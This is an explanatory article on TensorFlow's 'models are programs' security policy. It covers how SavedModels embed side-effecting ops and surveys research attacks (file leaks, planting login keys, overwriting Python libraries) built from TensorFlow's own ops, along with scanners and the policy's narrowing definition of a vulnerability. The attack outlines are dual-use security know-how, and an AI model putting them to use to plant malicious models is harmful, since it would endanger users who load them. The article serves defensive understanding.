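# TensorFlow's "models are programs" security policy and its consequences

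## What a TensorFlow model contains and how it runs

TensorFlow is an open-source library for building, training and running machine-learning models, especially neural networks. The Google Brain team wrote it to replace DistBelief, an internal system, and Google released it under the Apache 2.0 licence in November 2015. In *TensorFlow* (2015), Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues presented it as a way to run the same computation, with little or no change, on anything from a phone to a cluster of hundreds of machines.

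When version 2.21 came out in March 2026, *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026) announced that Google's TensorFlow team would from then on work only on security and bug fixes, dependency updates, and contributions from outside developers. It recommended Keras 3, JAX and PyTorch for new work in generative AI. TensorFlow is still widely used, however. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of Python developers that put usage at 48% for TensorFlow and 60% for PyTorch.

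Many people first use TensorFlow through Keras, its default high-level interface. A developer describes a model in Keras as an arrangement of layers, and TensorFlow handles the details. Since version 3.0, Keras also runs on other frameworks, and its news and releases appear on its own site (TensorFlow, 2025).

TensorFlow's maintainers equate using an untrusted model with running untrusted code in the project's security policy, a file called SECURITY.md with the title "Using TensorFlow Securely". To judge that claim, readers need to know what a model file contains and what a computer does with it. Even a model that only multiplies a number by five can illustrate both.

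### Graphs, ops and kernels

TensorFlow represents a computation as a graph of nodes connected by directed edges. Each node represents one operation, or op, such as multiplying two matrices or reading a file. The edges carry tensors, which are arrays of numbers or text with any number of dimensions. A single number is a tensor with zero dimensions.

An op is a name and a specification of its inputs and outputs. A kernel is the compiled code that runs the op on a given type of device. A developer who follows TensorFlow's *Create an op* first registers the op's name, inputs and outputs, then writes one or more kernels in C++, perhaps one for CPUs and another for GPUs. The standard ops and their kernels come with the TensorFlow installation. A graph contains the names of ops, their settings and the connections between them, but no machine code. The copy of TensorFlow on the user's machine supplies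 the code for each op.

To save a graph to a file, TensorFlow converts it to a GraphDef, which is essentially a list of nodes. TensorFlow's *Introduction to graphs and tf.function* includes a printed GraphDef for a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Each node has a name, an op, its inputs and a few attributes, such as the type of number it handles. One node compares the input with zero, and another, whose op is "StatelessIf", selects one of two small functions based on the result. Graphs can therefore branch, and other ops allow them to loop.

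According to Abadi and colleagues, TensorFlow runs a graph by keeping a count, for each node, of the nodes it depends on that have not yet run. When the count reaches zero, the node joins a queue, the device runs its kernel, and the counts of all the nodes that depend on it go down by one. On a single machine, all of this can happen inside the same operating-system process as the program that called the model. A process is a running program with its own memory, and the operating system normally decides which files and connections it may use based on the account that started it.

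### From Python code to a prediction

The following model computes y = 5x. It is a variation on the example in TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format*.

```python
class TimesFive(tf.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.weight = tf.Variable(5.0)

    @tf.function(input_signature=[tf.TensorSpec([], tf.float32)])
    def __call__(self, x):
        return self.weight * x
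```

The model has one variable, the weight, and one function, which takes a number x and returns the weight times x. The weight here is set to 5, but in a real model it would come from training. The guide trains its version to output 10 for an input of 2, and each training step adjusts the weight to reduce the squared error. With the guide's step size of 0.05, a step closes 40% of the remaining distance to 5, so ten steps take the weight from 2 to about 4.98.

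The model's author first runs this Python code. The `@tf.function` line makes TensorFlow trace the function, which means running the Python once and recording the ops it calls in a graph. For this model, the graph contains little more than a placeholder for x, an op that reads the weight and an op that multiplies. After tracing, TensorFlow runs the graph instead of the Python. In an example from TensorFlow's guide to graphs, a function containing a Python print statement runs three times but prints its message only once, because the print statement runs during tracing and, since it is not an op, is not recorded in the graph. So far, everything has run on the author's machine with the author's permissions.

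Next the author calls `tf.saved_model.save`, and TensorFlow writes a directory to disk. This directory is a SavedModel, TensorFlow's native format for a complete model.

| Part of the directory | What it holds | In the y = 5x model |
|---|---|---|
| `saved_model.pb` | The graph, plus any signatures (named lists of inputs and outputs) | Placeholder, read weight, multiply |
| `variables/` | A checkpoint: the values of the model's variables | 5.0 |
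| `assets/` | Files that the graph needs, such as a vocabulary list | Nothing |
| `assets.extra/` | Optional files for people or other tools, which TensorFlow does not use | Absent |
| `fingerprint.pb` | Hashes that identify the contents | Hashes |

An older TensorFlow README gives the same layout without the fingerprint. The table omits the Python source because it isn't saved in the directory. TensorFlow's guide states that saving discards Python functions and data. This is a large part of the format's appeal, because a server written in C++ with no Python installed can load the same directory and get the same answers.

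Someone else now downloads the directory and calls `tf.saved_model.load`. TensorFlow reads the graph, recreates the variable and fills in 5.0 from the checkpoint. The multiplication has not run yet, but loading already runs ops, because restoring a variable is itself an op. A SavedModel can also name other ops to run at this stage, for instance to fill lookup tables. TensorFlow's *Module* entry for `main_op` documents the deprecated version 1 function that built such a sequence. From here on, the model runs in the user's process, with the user's permissions rather than its creator's.

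Finally, the user calls the loaded model with x = 3. TensorFlow feeds 3 into the placeholder and runs the op that reads the weight. Once both inputs to the multiplication are available, its kernel runs on the processor, and TensorFlow returns 15 to the user's program.

### Adding an op that writes a file

Multiplication has no effect apart from its result. Other ops do, and programmers call these effects side effects. TensorFlow's *tf.io.write_file* entry describes one such op, which takes a file name and some text and writes the text to that file, creating the file, and the directory if need be, where they do not exist. Adding it to the model takes one line:

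```python
    def __call__(self, x):
        tf.io.write_file("note.txt", "The model ran.\n")
        return self.weight * x
```

The author traces and saves the model as before, and the graph in `saved_model.pb` now has a file-writing node next to the multiplication. The user loads the model, calls it with 3 and gets 15, but now also has a new file called note.txt on disk. The returned value doesn't show that a file was written, and neither would a signature, since both versions of the model take one number and return one number.

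When TensorFlow runs a graph, it executes only the nodes needed for the return value and for certain documented side effects. It skips an unused lookup, for example, even if that lookup would have failed with an error. But it does not skip writing a file, so the extra node runs even though the answer does not depend on it. The security company HiddenLayer tried almost the same experiment, and its *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023) describes a saved model that returned its input plus two and also wrote a file containing the word "Hello!".

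The op has only the permissions of the account running TensorFlow, so the write fails if that account can't write to the folder, and the op can reach system files if the account is an administrator's. In an earlier version of the policy, which HiddenLayer quoted in May 2023, TensorFlow's maintainers wrote that a running graph may read and write files, exchange data over the network and start other processes, all "with the permission of the TensorFlow process". On an ordinary laptop, that usually means the graph can do whatever the user can, including opening their documents and often their saved passwords and access keys.

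TensorFlow has good reasons to include ops that read and write files. The 2015 white paper by Abadi and colleagues lists Save and Restore among the built-in ops, because a training run spread over hundreds of machines has to write its variables to disk periodically or lose everything when one machine fails. A language model may need to read its vocabulary from a file before it can process a word. File access was therefore part of the design, but nothing inside the process separates file operations the user would want from those the user would not.

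A SavedModel's graph cannot include arbitrary Python code because, as HiddenLayer's researchers note, the op for calling Python code does not survive saving. The graph can use only the ops that the user's installation provides.

### Why a table of numbers is the wrong picture

A TensorFlow checkpoint is roughly what people often imagine a trained model to be, a very large table of numbers, the weights, which some program reads and multiplies. According to TensorFlow's *Training checkpoints*, a checkpoint records the exact value of every parameter but contains no description of the computation, so it is normally useful only to someone who also has the model's source code. For example, the checkpoint for y = 5x holds the number 5.0 but nothing to indicate that x should be multiplied by it.

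A SavedModel contains both the table of weights and the instructions for using it. The checkpoints for the two versions of the small model hold identical values, and the only one of interest is 5.0. Examining every weight would not distinguish the two versions, because the op that writes a file is in `saved_model.pb`.

A downloaded model that works immediately must include its computation in some form. Digregorio and colleagues classify file formats by whether a single file or directory is enough to rebuild the model. A SavedModel meets this test, but a checkpoint doesn't, and they describe checkpoints as a tool for training rather than sharing. Keras has its own format for sharing complete models, a ZIP archive with the extension .keras that holds the weights and a text description of the layers. The archive can also contain Python code, in what Keras calls Lambda layers, and a loading option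 called safe mode is meant to block it.

### Terms from software security

The file-writing model would be harmless if the user had written it. It becomes a risk when it comes from someone else, now often through a model hub, a site where people publish and download trained models. Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, has over 2.1 million models by the count of Digregorio and colleagues. Kaggle, another hub, took over the models of Google's TensorFlow Hub in 2023. Here, an untrusted model means a graph, SavedModel or checkpoint that comes from, or was altered by, someone the user has no reason to trust.

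A sandbox limits which files, network connections and system resources a process can reach. Inside a sandbox with no access to the user's folders, the small model would still return 15, but its note would be saved in a temporary directory or not saved at all. The earlier policy text gave nsjail, a Google tool for Linux, as an example.

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what the attacker wants. In the threat model used by Digregorio and colleagues, the attacker crafts a malicious model file to run arbitrary code on the victim's system. In a different threat model, the model could be benign and the attacker could control only the images that users submit to it. TensorFlow's maintainers expect anyone reporting a flaw to describe an attack that breaks the assumptions of the project's own threat model.

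Those assumptions matter because they determine the security boundary, which is the limit a project promises attackers cannot cross. In a web browser, for example, a page may run code on a visitor's computer, but that code must not read the visitor's files at will. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker cross the boundary. The same behaviour, such as creating a file on disk, can therefore be correctly classed as a vulnerability in one project and a feature in another.

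Once a project accepts that it has a vulnerability, it usually publishes a security advisory that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. TensorFlow's advisory numbers begin with TFSA. For example, TFSA-2019-001 covers a crash in decoding GIF images in version 1.12 and earlier, which Baidu Security Lab reported. Many vulnerabilities also receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a shared public name for the flaw. Companies use software that checks their installed programs against lists of CVEs and warns them when one needs an update. Behaviour that no project counts as a vulnerability generally gets no CVE, so this software has no entry to match it against.

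## The claim that using an untrusted model is running untrusted code

TensorFlow's current security policy states, under the heading "TensorFlow models are programs", that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". Models are graphs of ops, which TensorFlow executes, and the available ops are so powerful that anyone loading a graph from an untrusted source "should assume that the TensorFlow process effectively executes arbitrary code". Arbitrary code execution, usually the worst thing a malicious file can achieve, means that an attacker can make someone else's computer carry out any instructions the attacker chooses.

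An older version of the policy, in a copy from 2019, gives more of the reasoning. If an untrusted party supplies kernels or the Python that builds a graph, the user's computer runs that party's compiled code or Python. TensorFlow's maintainers reach the same conclusion even for a saved graph that contains neither, because of what the ops can do. They compare running a graph to running a program in an interpreted language such as Python. A Python script also contains no machine code, since the interpreter provides that, but it can still do harm.

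The argument therefore depends more on the ops than on the graph. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, also represents a model as a graph, but it permits only a limited set of predefined operators. Digregorio and colleagues judged in their 2025 study of model loading that this makes arbitrary code execution unlikely. They put SavedModel among the formats that allow arbitrary code execution by design. If TensorFlow likewise offered only arithmetic, a malicious graph could return wrong answers or use up the computer's memory, but it would have no op for opening the user's files. In 2019 the maintainers said that restricting untrusted graphs to a few safe ops was possible in theory, but they still recommended a sandbox.

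The claim is about running graphs. Compiling a model means translating its graph into machine code for a particular processor, and the maintainers expect this to be safe as long as the user uses the recommended entry points.

The maintainers also use the equivalence between models and code as a premise elsewhere in the policy. In eager mode, TensorFlow runs each op as soon as Python reaches it and skips some checks on array shapes. The maintainers rate the security risk as low because exploiting the missing checks would require control of the model, and anyone with that control can already run code.

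### Checkpoints and the values a graph acts on

A checkpoint contains values but no ops. Someone who loads an untrusted checkpoint into their own graph still chooses its ops, so the maintainers make no blanket claim about this case and write in the current policy that the risk "depends on the code or graph that you are working with".

The risk is small for the graph that computes y = 5x. If a stranger changes the weight from 5.0 to 7.0, the model returns 21 instead of 15 for an input of 3, but the graph does nothing with the weight except multiply by it.

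The 2019 copy has an example in which a stored value does more. It involves `tf.cond`, an op that runs one of two branches of a graph depending on a condition. Suppose that the condition depends on a variable, and that one branch is harmless and the other is not. Whoever supplies the variable's value then selects the branch. The small model needs only one more variable to show this:

```python
class TimesFive(tf.Module):
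    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.weight = tf.Variable(5.0)
        self.write_log = tf.Variable(0.0)

    @tf.function(input_signature=[tf.TensorSpec([], tf.float32)])
    def __call__(self, x):
        if self.write_log > 0:
            tf.io.write_file("note.txt", "The model ran.\n")
        return self.weight * x
```

During tracing, TensorFlow converts the `if` into a `tf.cond` and records both branches in the graph. The model's owner leaves `write_log` at zero, perhaps because the log was only useful for debugging. The table shows the result of calling the same graph with x = 3 after loading each of three checkpoints.

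| Checkpoint | `weight` | `write_log` | Output | New file on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's | 5.0 | 0.0 | 15 | None |
| A stranger's, with a different weight | 7.0 | 0.0 | 21 | None |
| A stranger's, with a different switch | 5.0 | 1.0 | 15 | `note.txt` |

With the last checkpoint, the output is correct and the owner wrote every op in the graph, but a stranger decided that the graph would create a file. The stranger can choose between the graph's branches but cannot add one, so a checkpoint can do no more harm than the graph already allows. The maintainers conclude that graphs can have their own vulnerabilities, much as a Python program can be unsafe even when the interpreter works correctly.

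The current policy replaces the `tf.cond` example with one involving a file path. TensorFlow variables can hold text as well as numbers, and a graph might use a text variable to build the path of its log file. A stranger's checkpoint can then change that variable so that the log overwrites another file. The graph's owner need not have written an unsafe branch, because writing a log is harmless unless someone else chooses the destination. The maintainers warn that such a checkpoint could lead to arbitrary reading, writing or execution.

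In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues viewed checkpoints more favorably, classing them as relatively security-oriented because they store only numerical parameters. They noted, however, that the user must then get the model's code from somewhere else and trust that instead. The two views differ partly because the researchers were looking for files that run an attacker's code when loaded, whereas the maintainers also worry about what a graph does with the values later. But the file-path example is evidence against describing checkpoints as purely numerical.

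This matters most to people who run checkpoints on behalf of others. The 2019 copy mentions a host who compares the quality of models that share one fixed architecture, as a competition organiser might. The maintainers tell such a host to audit the graph carefully and run TensorFlow in a sandbox. For the audit, the host would have to find every op with side effects and work out which variables can influence it.

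In its advice on servers that several customers share, the current policy is less careful to distinguish checkpoints from graphs. The maintainers write that anyone who provides "models, graphs or checkpoints can execute code" within the service, which is an exaggeration for a checkpoint of y = 5x.

### Servers that run any graph they receive

TensorFlow includes a server, `tf.train.Server`, that lets machines send each other work when a computation is spread across them. According to TensorFlow's maintainers, the server accepts connections from anywhere and executes the graphs it receives without checking them. By default, it has no authorisation protocol and sends messages unencrypted, for speed. Anyone with access to the network can therefore execute arbitrary code with the privileges of the user who started the server, without having to persuade anyone to download a model.

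The maintainers intend `tf.train.Server` for internal communication only. In 2019 they told users to isolate the network that a cluster of these servers runs on, for instance by using a cloud provider's private network.

`ModelServer`, the standard program in TensorFlow Serving, answers requests for predictions. It also has no authentication by default, but its operator chooses the graphs in advance. A stranger who connects can run those graphs on inputs of their choice but cannot send a new graph. In the 2019 copy, TensorFlow's maintainers considered it possible to expose a `ModelServer` directly to an untrusted network, provided the operator had carefully audited the graphs.

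The maintainers treat the two servers so differently because they regard a model as a program. Anyone who chooses the graph is choosing what program runs, whereas someone who controls only the input has to find a flaw in the graph or in TensorFlow to do damage. An operator who lets customers upload their own models to a `ModelServer` gives up that protection. The server runs all the graphs in parallel, and the current policy makes the operator responsible for isolating customers from each other.

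### Attacks built from TensorFlow's own ops

The claim that TensorFlow's ops are powerful enough to amount to arbitrary code can be tested. HiddenLayer's researchers made an early attempt in 2023, using ops whose names make clear that they read, write or list files. HiddenLayer reported the results to Google, whose security team replied that the issue was not severe enough to track as a security bug and that users should run untrusted models in a sandbox.

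Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the claim much more systematically in *My model is malware to you*, a paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their attack, TensorAbuse, depends on TensorFlow functions that survive saving and so reach the victim inside the SavedModel. They call these functions persistent APIs, and they developed one technique to find them and another that uses large language models to classify what each can do. In TensorFlow 2.15.0 they identified 1,083 persistent APIs with five main capabilities. The attacks use capabilities that a function's name or usual purpose may not reveal, such as file access and network messaging.

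Zhu and colleagues then used 20 of these APIs to make five attack primitives, or building blocks, and combined the primitives into four complete attacks. Those 20 are fewer than 2% of the 1,083 functions that survive saving, most of which may be harmless.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) obtained the four demonstrations from the TensorAbuse repository, ran them, and described them in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. The last column of the table distinguishes what the model does on its own from what needs another program.

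| Attack | What happens when the user calls the model | Does another program have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| File leak | The model reads a private file and sends it to a remote server | No |
| IP exposure | The model contacts a remote server, which learns the user's network address | No |
| Code execution | The model writes a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library | Yes, a Python program has to import the library |
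| Shell access | The model adds the attacker's key to those the computer accepts for remote login, and sends out the username | Yes, the attacker has to log in |

All four attacks take effect during inference, when the user calls the model to get a prediction, so a user who tested one of these models only by loading it would not see the attack.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the four attacks on Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and Protect AI's scanner ModelScan, none of which detected any of them. The researchers reported their findings to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan, and were still working with them on the problem at the time of publication.

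Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, repeated the test on newer versions of the scanners. ModelScan now flagged the file leak and shell access attacks, and another scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all four. But both tools gave identical warnings about harmless models that contained the same ops, so Ali and Case did not count the warnings as detections. Ordinary code presents the same difficulty. A backup program and a data-stealing program may call the same functions to read files and send them over a network, and differ only in which files they send and where.

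Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, runs a model and monitors its requests to the operating system. It detected all four attacks, as did the tool Digregorio and colleagues built in 2026. Both results also show that the attacks work outside the laboratory where they were invented.

Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle in the spring of 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious, none of them a SavedModel. This is weak evidence that SavedModels are safe, since TensorFlow and Keras models together made up only 0.8% of those scanned. But it does suggest that attackers currently have easier options, chiefly Python's pickle format, which can run code as soon as a program loads the file.

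### A second search, and a missing op

Nabeel and Starov (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, carried out a similar search on TensorFlow 2.18.0 in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, presented at the Virus Bulletin conference in Berlin. They argue that malware needs four core capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over a network and receiving it. TensorFlow has ops that openly do some of these things, but a scanner can easily look for their names, so Nabeel and Starov looked for functions whose documented purpose is something else.

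A language-model agent analyzed TensorFlow's source code using four tools. In such an agent, a language model plans a step, uses a tool, reads the result and then plans the next step. One tool identified functions that remain in a model after it is saved, and another assessed whether those functions could perform any of the four core functions. A third looked up TensorFlow's documentation, and the fourth searched the web for unofficial accounts of how a function behaves.

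Nabeel and Starov list seven examples they checked by hand. For instance, a function for building a dataset can read a file, a printing function can append text to one, and a debugging function can send data to another computer. They don't give a total comparable to the 1,083 of Zhu and colleagues. They recommend that a person check the agent's output, because the language model sometimes wrote sample code that did not fully work.

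Their two demonstrations need similar caution. One model is meant to read a secret file and send it away, and the other to fetch a malicious program and save it on the victim's disk. As printed, both call ordinary Python code from the graph. That code isn't saved with the model, according to TensorFlow's documentation for *tf.py_function*, so a victim who downloaded either model would receive the graph without it. This doesn't affect the list of functions, and other researchers have successfully run the file leak from TensorAbuse, which achieves the same result as the first demonstration.

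In the second demonstration, something has to start the malicious program once it is on the disk. Nabeel and Starov write that "we do not have a direct execution primitive", meaning that they found no op that tells the operating system to run a program. Their model instead adds the program to a startup file for the user's command shell, and the shell runs the program when it next reads that file.

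### How exact the equivalence is

Taken literally, "equivalent" goes a little too far. An ordinary malicious program runs the attacker's code as soon as the user opens it, and it can start other programs immediately. In the 2019 copy, TensorFlow's maintainers wrote that a graph could also start new processes, but the published attacks do not do so directly. The code execution attack in TensorAbuse and the demonstration by Nabeel and Starov both write a file that another program must then run.

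The indirect route can fail. Suppose a company runs TensorFlow under an account that can write only to one temporary folder, and no other program loads anything from that folder. A malicious graph could write its file there, but the file would never be executed, whereas a malicious program run under the same account would still execute the attacker's code.

On an ordinary laptop, the difference matters much less. The user's account can normally edit its own startup files and Python libraries, so the extra step only delays the attacker. Stealing files requires no extra step, so a model can send the user's passwords or access keys to an attacker's server without any op starting a new process.

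Bugs in TensorFlow may give an attacker a more direct route. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* lists a bug in an op that counts values. In versions before 2.11.1 and 2.12, the op crashed with a memory access error when it ran with TensorFlow's XLA compiler and one of its inputs had the wrong shape. Many such errors only stop the program, but attackers can sometimes use a memory error to run their own machine code. Someone who writes a malicious graph can choose any op in the installation and give it any input, so they can trigger bugs that no normal model would. The current policy accepts memory errors in ops as security issues only if an attacker can exploit them through benign, production-grade models, so users cannot count on the project to treat the remaining bugs as urgent.

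The maintainers' wording is more guarded than their heading. They call models "practically" programs and write that users "should assume" the process "effectively" executes arbitrary code. The evidence supports this well as advice about what to assume. To make a narrower claim, the maintainers would have to list the safe ops and keep that list correct as they change the code. The two searches show how hard this would be, because a function for printing or debugging can turn out to write files or contact other machines. For whole graphs, equating the use of an untrusted model with running untrusted code is prudent and overstates the danger only slightly. For checkpoints, the overstatement can be large, since the result depends on a graph that the user may know to be harmless.

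The comparison with code also misleads about harmless models. Ordinary programs vary so much that file access that is normal for one text editor would be strange for another. Digregorio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that models vary far less, because each is a variation on what its framework can do. They ran harmless models and listed the actions to expect from PyTorch and Keras during loading and inference, and from TensorFlow during inference. The combined lists had only 27 distinct entries, and their tool treats any other action as suspicious. A malicious model may be able to do almost anything a program can, but because harmless models do very little, defenders can spot malicious actions more easily than they can in software in general.

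There is still little evidence for this idea in TensorFlow itself. The harmless examples included 100 SavedModels that the researchers generated themselves. Their large test, on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, covered only PyTorch and Keras files and only the loading phase. The TensorAbuse attacks begin later, when a user asks for a prediction.

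## Which bugs TensorFlow accepts as vulnerabilities

TensorFlow's maintainers equate using a stranger's model with running a stranger's code, so they don't consider a model that steals files a vulnerability in TensorFlow. Errors in TensorFlow's own code are harder to classify. For example, a malicious graph might give a multiplication op strange arguments that make its kernel write outside the memory it should use. For years the maintainers counted such bugs as vulnerabilities and published advisories for them, regardless of who wrote the graph. They now treat most of them as ordinary bugs.

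### The current rule

Under the current policy, TensorFlow's maintainers recognise a vulnerability only if the problem occurs in a scenario that they describe as safe. They spread the criteria over several headings, but someone with a bug to report has four main questions to answer:

1. Does the attack require the victim to use a model, graph or checkpoint from the attacker? If so, the bug is not a vulnerability.
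2. Does the attacker's data arrive in a format that the maintainers consider safe? Eight formats qualify: PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, RAW, RAW_PADDED, CSV and PROTO. Users should process untrusted data in any other format inside a sandbox, and a bug in handling it is not a vulnerability.
3. Does the bug corrupt memory in an op, meaning that the kernel overwrites memory it should have left alone? It then counts only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through "production-grade, benign models".
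4. Does the harm come from one model exhausting a shared server, or from missing barriers between the server's customers? The maintainers exclude both.

Suppose a company writes its own model to label photos. Users upload PNG files, and the model's graph decodes each one, shrinks it to a fixed size and classifies it. A bug in the PNG decoder is reachable because every upload passes through it. If the shrinking op has a bug that appears only when the target size is negative, that bug is not reachable, because the company set the size in the graph and no upload can change it. A bug must also be exploitable, meaning an attacker can gain something from it. The maintainers don't define "production-grade" or "benign".

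Reporters submit bugs through Google's Bug Hunters form. The maintainers ask for a minimal example and an attack scenario that violates their threat model. For memory corruption in a model, they also ask the reporter to "demonstrate an exploit against one of Alphabet's models" on TensorFlow Hub (Alphabet is Google's parent company). This request is narrower than the rule, which a bug in another company's production model would also satisfy. The maintainers don't say whether they reject reports without such an exploit.

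The eight formats do not include JPEG, the usual format for photographs. The maintainers chose the formats based on the "security history" of the libraries that read them. Many developers would probably not guess that a service accepting JPEG uploads from the public is outside the safe scenarios unless it decodes them in a sandbox.

Video is also missing. The maintainers warn that an attacker could use a malicious video to run arbitrary code through "a vulnerability in the TensorFlow code that handles videos", and they advise users to install security patches against such vulnerabilities. This is inconsistent with their own definition, under which the bug would not be a vulnerability.

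The exclusion for denial of service (making a system unavailable) covers a model that brings down a server, but not a user who crashes someone else's model by sending bad data. For example, the vulnerability tracker stack.watch lists CVE-2025-0649, published in May 2025, for a flaw that let JSON input crash TensorFlow Serving. JSON is not one of the eight formats, so flaws involving unlisted formats can still receive CVEs.

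### The 2019 rule

In 2019, TensorFlow's maintainers considered an op's behaviour a vulnerability if it fell outside the op's specification, regardless of who had supplied the graph. Their example of acceptable behaviour was a `FileWriter` writing a file. A `MatMul`, which multiplies matrices, would be vulnerable if it allowed someone to run arbitrary machine code. By this test, the version of the y = 5x model that writes note.txt reveals no vulnerability.

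The maintainers added a general rule that TensorFlow must not access memory it does not own or "terminate in an unclean way". Their example was `tf.tile`, an op that repeats a tensor and can easily be set to make more copies than fit in memory. A crash in that case is a vulnerability, but an error message is correct behavior, even if the surrounding system cannot handle the error. A later advisory, TFSA-2021-196, covers such a case, an overflow and crash in `tf.tile` when the tensor is large.

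Many later advisories have "CHECK fail" in their titles. A CHECK is a test in TensorFlow's C++ code that stops the whole process if a condition is false. This is a nuisance for a researcher running a script, but on a server it can cut off every user at once.

The 2019 text had no list of safe formats. If malicious input could trigger side effects or incorrect behaviour, the maintainers considered this a bug and "likely a vulnerability". They advised people to sandbox any system exposed to untrusted input, but a vulnerability still counted as one even if the user had ignored this advice.

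Reporting was also easier. Researchers emailed a small security team, which promised to acknowledge reports within one business day and respond in detail within seven days. Researchers had to explain who could exploit the flaw and what an attacker would gain, but did not have to build an exploit.

A later version of TensorFlow's old policy kept the same definition of a vulnerability but dropped both deadlines. The maintainers wrote that how quickly they took in reports would depend on the number of reports and the size of the team. They would fix serious vulnerabilities quickly and leave the rest for a quarterly release. The current policy keeps the quarterly batches but has no separate promise for serious vulnerabilities.

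TensorFlow also reduced support for older releases. The later version of its old policy promised fixes, where possible, for every release up to a year old. The release notes for TensorFlow 2.11.1, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, told users to move to the latest version or patch vulnerabilities themselves.

The maintainers probably rewrote the rule between May 2023 and May 2024. HiddenLayer quoted the old wording in May 2023, and a search index dates a copy of the new text to 20 May 2024. The new text gives no reason for the change. It mentions the size of the team to explain slow fixes, not the narrower definition.

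### Six cases under both texts

The verdicts below are readings of the two texts, not rulings by the maintainers.

| Case | Vulnerability in 2019? | Vulnerability now? |
|---|---|---|
| A graph writes a file | No, the op is meant to do this | No, the model is untrusted |
| A crafted graph corrupts memory in a kernel | Yes | No, unless an attacker can also exploit the bug through a benign production model |
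| An op crashes because of a bad argument | Yes, if the process dies instead of returning an error | No, if only the graph's author can set the argument; unclear if a user's data can |
| A malformed PNG corrupts memory in the decoder | Yes | Yes, if an attacker can exploit it |
| A malformed video does the same | Probably | No, the format is not on the list |
| A malicious checkpoint causes harm | Only if TensorFlow itself misbehaves | No, the checkpoint is untrusted |

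The two texts agree about the file-writing graph and mostly agree about the PNG. The current rule is narrower in the other four cases.

CVE-2022-23594 is an example of a bug triggered by a crafted graph. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2022-23594 Detail*, an attacker could alter a SavedModel on disk to make TensorFlow crash while converting the model's graph for a compiler, and in some cases read or write memory out of bounds. The attack starts with a malicious model, which would now count heavily against the report. In 2022 the maintainers accepted the report and expected to find more weaknesses of the same kind, adding, "We will patch them as they are discovered."

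The result today is not quite certain, because the maintainers now describe compiling a model through the recommended entry points as safe. A compilation bug could still qualify as a vulnerability, even though running the same model would be discouraged.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3369* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a crash caused by a bad argument to `Mfcc`, an op that prepares audio for tasks such as speech recognition. The op crashed if the number of filter channels was set to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer. Someone who only sends audio to a finished model would not normally control that setting. The maintainers published the bug as TFSA-2022-158 under the old rule, but the current rule would exclude it unless some benign model let its users choose the number.

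One of the 2023 advisories collected by GitLab describes a crash that an attacker can trigger just by sending data, without controlling the graph. A model with a single `Convolution3DTranspose` layer works on normal inputs but crashes if an input has a dimension of zero. A one-layer test model is hardly production-grade, though, and a failed CHECK stops the process without corrupting memory, so the policy's current text does not make clear whether this bug counts as a vulnerability.

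Bugs in reading files are the clearest cases that TensorFlow still accepts as vulnerabilities. TFSA-2022-047 concerns a PNG decoder that kept using memory after releasing it. TFSA-2023-004 covers a crash on GIFs with many frames, caused by overflowing a signed 32-bit integer. A full HD frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, or 6,220,800 values, so the total passes 2³¹ (about 2.147 billion) at 346 frames. A user could trigger this bug by accident with a screen recording of about 12 seconds at 30 frames per second.

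Checkpoints show the old rule's distinction most clearly. If a stranger's checkpoint flips the `write_log` switch in the y = 5x model, the flaw is in the owner's graph, and in 2019 the maintainers would not have blamed TensorFlow. But in 2021 they published TFSA-2021-193, about missing checks in TensorFlow's own code for loading checkpoints. Under the current rule, both cases count as using an untrusted checkpoint, which is discouraged.

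### The rise and end of the numbered advisories

TensorFlow published few advisories at first. In an early TensorFlow list, advisory numbers go up to 6 for 2018 and 2 for 2019. In a later list, they go up to 34 for 2020, 200 for 2021, 170 for 2022 and 20 for 2023.

A few groups account for much of the rise. Of the 200 advisories in 2021, 176 credit security researchers at the Chinese companies Baidu, Qihoo 360 or both. In 2022, 42 advisories credit researchers at Brown University, and 39 cover bugs that TensorFlow's own developers found. In 2023, 15 of the 20 advisories credit Qihoo 360.

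Many such bugs are found by fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. TensorFlow has over a thousand ops, many with several arguments, so a good fuzzer can produce dozens of reports in one campaign. For example, *SkipFuzz* (2022) reported 43 TensorFlow vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed 23 as new, and 13 received CVEs.

The yearly totals make the fall from 2022 to 2023 look steeper than it was, because the maintainers published advisories in batches tied to releases. The 2022 list covers four releases, while the 2023 list covers only one. Grouping the advisories by listed version number shows a smoother trend.

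| Release | Advisories |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 108 |
| 2.6 | 58 |
| 2.7 | 34 |
| 2.8 | 59 |
| 2.9 | 24 |
| 2.10 | 60 |
| 2.11 | 27 |
| 2.12 | 20 |

The count fell only from 27 to 20 between versions 2.11 and 2.12, but the numbering stopped after version 2.12, which was released in March 2023.

The list is a fixed copy stored with the source code of Google's Chromium browser, so it may be missing later advisories. It also omits some flaws, including the crash in `Convolution3DTranspose`. However, CVE records show almost the same pattern. The yearly counts from stack.watch are 201 for 2021, 164 for 2022, 22 for 2023, 1 for 2024 and 2 for 2025.

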